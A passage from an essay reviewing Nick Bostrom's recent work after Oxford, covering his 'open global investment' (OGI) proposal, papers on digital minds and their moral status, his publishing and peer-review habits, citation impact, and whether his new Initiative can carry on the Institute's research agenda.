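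OGI also does little to meet the criterion of "conditional stabilization", which requires that somebody be able to take drastic action, such as worldwide surveillance, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. If AI made it cheap to build a weapon that could kill everyone, shareholders in AGI Corp could vote on the company's products, but they couldn't police the world's laboratories. Bostrom leaves such tasks to governments and possible international agreements.

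### Digital minds

The 2018 paper also called for policies to prevent the mistreatment of conscious software. It warned that a country that protected digital workers could lose business to one that didn't. OGI could make this worse, because investors in a company with millions of possibly conscious workers would have a financial reason to oppose rights for those workers.

A digital person who can copy herself a million times could also outvote a city if each copy has a vote. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people buy influence by making copies. In a footnote, they suggest that a parent and its copies could divide the parent's original vote. This would stop copying from changing elections, but a child of such a parent would start life with half a vote or less.

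Bostrom and Shulman go further in "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", a long list of claims. They hold that a machine running the right computations could be conscious. They also argue that if an AI can give informed consent, people shouldn't make it work without that consent.

They don't think consent is enough protection, because a developer could design a mind that agrees to anything and then copy it as often as customers wanted. They also say people may owe compensation to AIs they restrict for public safety. One recommendation is to store AI systems instead of deleting them, so that people could make amends later if they turned out to have treated those systems badly.

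Bostrom and Shulman also address human safety. Digital societies might run much faster than ours, so their political upheavals could be more frequent. If major upheavals normally happened once a century, a thousandfold speedup would bring one about every five weeks. They conclude that people could live out a normal lifespan in such a world only if peace and basic protections were far more stable than they have ever been.

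The paper mostly dates from the Oxford years. Bostrom dates it to 2020 in the OGI references, and his homepage lists a version from 2023. In August 2026 he still listed it as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art*, though he doesn't always update such entries.

The 2018 paper's influence on Bostrom's later work is uneven. He cites it in the OGI paper when he discusses how humans and digital minds might one day live together, but he doesn't try to design the institutions they would need. In the timing paper, he puts digital minds with moral status among the "arcane" matters that he leaves out. That keeps the models simple, but the 2018 paper calls it plausible that the vast majority of all minds that will ever exist will be digital. Leaving them out could therefore greatly affect an overall judgment about when to launch.

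### Work that others now do

The Initiative has no known publications on biosecurity or technical AI safety, both of which had their own researchers at the Institute. It also isn't known to have continued the Institute's statistical work on extinction or its research on alien civilizations. Bostrom still writes about the need for alignment, but he hasn't published new methods for achieving it during this period.

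Some of the Institute's wider agenda has moved elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI took over much of the governance research when Dafoe's team left Oxford. Forethought's *Our research* lists, under the topic "Macrostrategy", a paper by James Tillman on how AI companies should write the documents that set out how their models should behave. Tillman's checklist includes whether a rule is useful in practice and whether outsiders can tell if a model follows it. The paper is much closer to the daily work of an AI company than anything Bostrom has written since leaving Oxford.

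Bostrom says the Institute "essentially served its purpose", because far more people now support this kind of research. That is plausible for AI safety, which the largest AI companies now pay researchers to study. But the conclusion is convenient for Bostrom, who founded the Institute and didn't want it to close, and wider support doesn't mean that anybody has taken over the Institute's less fashionable topics.

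### Working papers, friends and forums

At the Institute, Bostrom often published his papers in journals or academic books. He posted the openness paper in 2016 and published it in *Global Policy* the next year. The policy paper appeared in an Oxford University Press volume about four years after its first version. Its authors thank 37 people by name and several anonymous reviewers. By contrast, Bostrom posted a revised version of the OGI paper only seven weeks after the original. None of his three recent papers on AI is known to have gone through journal review.

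Losing his university post may have made journals less useful to Bostrom, but he had begun to move away from them before he left Oxford. His CV includes unpublished drafts from 2014 and 2022 under "Journal papers", and apart from the digital minds paper, the newest journal article there is from 2019.

Bostrom still asks knowledgeable people to read his drafts, as was the habit at the Institute, though there is no longer a shared office. He thanks 26 people in the OGI paper and ten in the timing paper, and seven are on both lists. Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, his former colleagues at the Institute, commented on both papers and on those of 2016 and 2018. Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse, who also read both recent papers, write for Forethought.

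These readers can catch mistakes and may well disagree with him. But Bostrom chooses whom to ask and which comments to accept, and many of the readers seem to come from a fairly small circle, since names repeat. In 2016 he also thanked Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, but none of them is on either recent list.

LessWrong users have raised some of the criticisms that a journal's referees might have raised, such as objections to the timing paper's 97 percent figure. Bostrom answered many of them publicly, so readers can judge his replies, whereas most journals keep referees' reports private.

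Forum users can't require changes before a paper comes out, though. An editor could have refused Bostrom's paper until he showed how his launch dates change when future generations count. On LessWrong, he could agree that the omission was important and leave the work for another time. The lack of review doesn't make his arguments wrong, and a bad referee can delay a good paper for years, but without review readers have to do more of the checking.

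### Citations and policy use

In July 2025 Bostrom claimed more than 31,000 academic citations for his work as a whole. That total doesn't show how often the recent papers are cited, and no reliable counts for each of them have been found. *Deep Utopia* has had serious reviews and several prizes, including one for "Fiction: Intrigue", but prizes don't show that other researchers use its ideas.

The cosmic host paper has the best evidence of use in research, since a critic on LessWrong built experiments with language models around it. The OGI paper has led to an explainer and a long online debate. The timing paper has reached the largest audience, and newspapers and broadcasters were still discussing it in November 2026.

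No government is known to have based a policy on any of the four main works. Anthropic's stock market listing fits parts of OGI, but companies with large computing bills have an obvious reason to sell shares regardless of Bostrom's work. It's still early to judge, because the OGI paper was only about 17 months old by December 2026, while the Institute had nineteen years to build its contacts with officials.

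### What independence has changed

The Initiative is free of the Oxford rules that stopped the Institute from hiring and raising money. Bostrom no longer needs the faculty's permission to accept a grant, and he can choose a researcher without convening a university appointment panel. He can also write a paper like "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" without worrying about whether other philosophers will think it respectable. (He was writing strange papers at Oxford too, so this last freedom may not have changed much.)

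So far he doesn't seem to have used the freedom to hire researchers. The freedom may have given him more time to write, since he published the long OGI and timing papers less than eight months apart, but this is weak evidence because he also finished *Deep Utopia* during the hiring freeze. As of December 2026, he has no known newer book, research paper or academic post, and IBTimes UK still called him a former Oxford professor when it covered his November interview.

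### One author and an institute

Bostrom's early career is the best reason to think that the agenda can survive in a small organization. He held only junior academic posts when he published his first major paper on existential risk in 2002, and the simulation argument and "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. All three papers predate the Institute and shaped much of its later work. The Institute opened with three researchers. Bostrom now has about as much help as he had then, along with a circle of expert readers that took two decades to build.

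This is a strong argument about Bostrom's own work, but it leaves out what his colleagues wrote without him, including the study that estimated the natural rate of extinction, the paper on errors in risk calculations, and the analysis of why we see no aliens. His own research was often collaborative too. Eight of the fifteen papers dated 2010 to 2019 under "Journal papers" in his CV had co-authors, while he wrote all four main works of the recent period alone.

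Young researchers at the Institute learned from its senior staff and took the work to other organizations, where it can continue without Bostrom. Nobody at the Initiative is publicly known to be ready to continue his research if he retires.

This is a serious loss if crucial considerations can come from any subject, because a biologist, an economist and an astronomer would look for them in different places. It also helps if they work near the director and can tell him when his basic approach is wrong.
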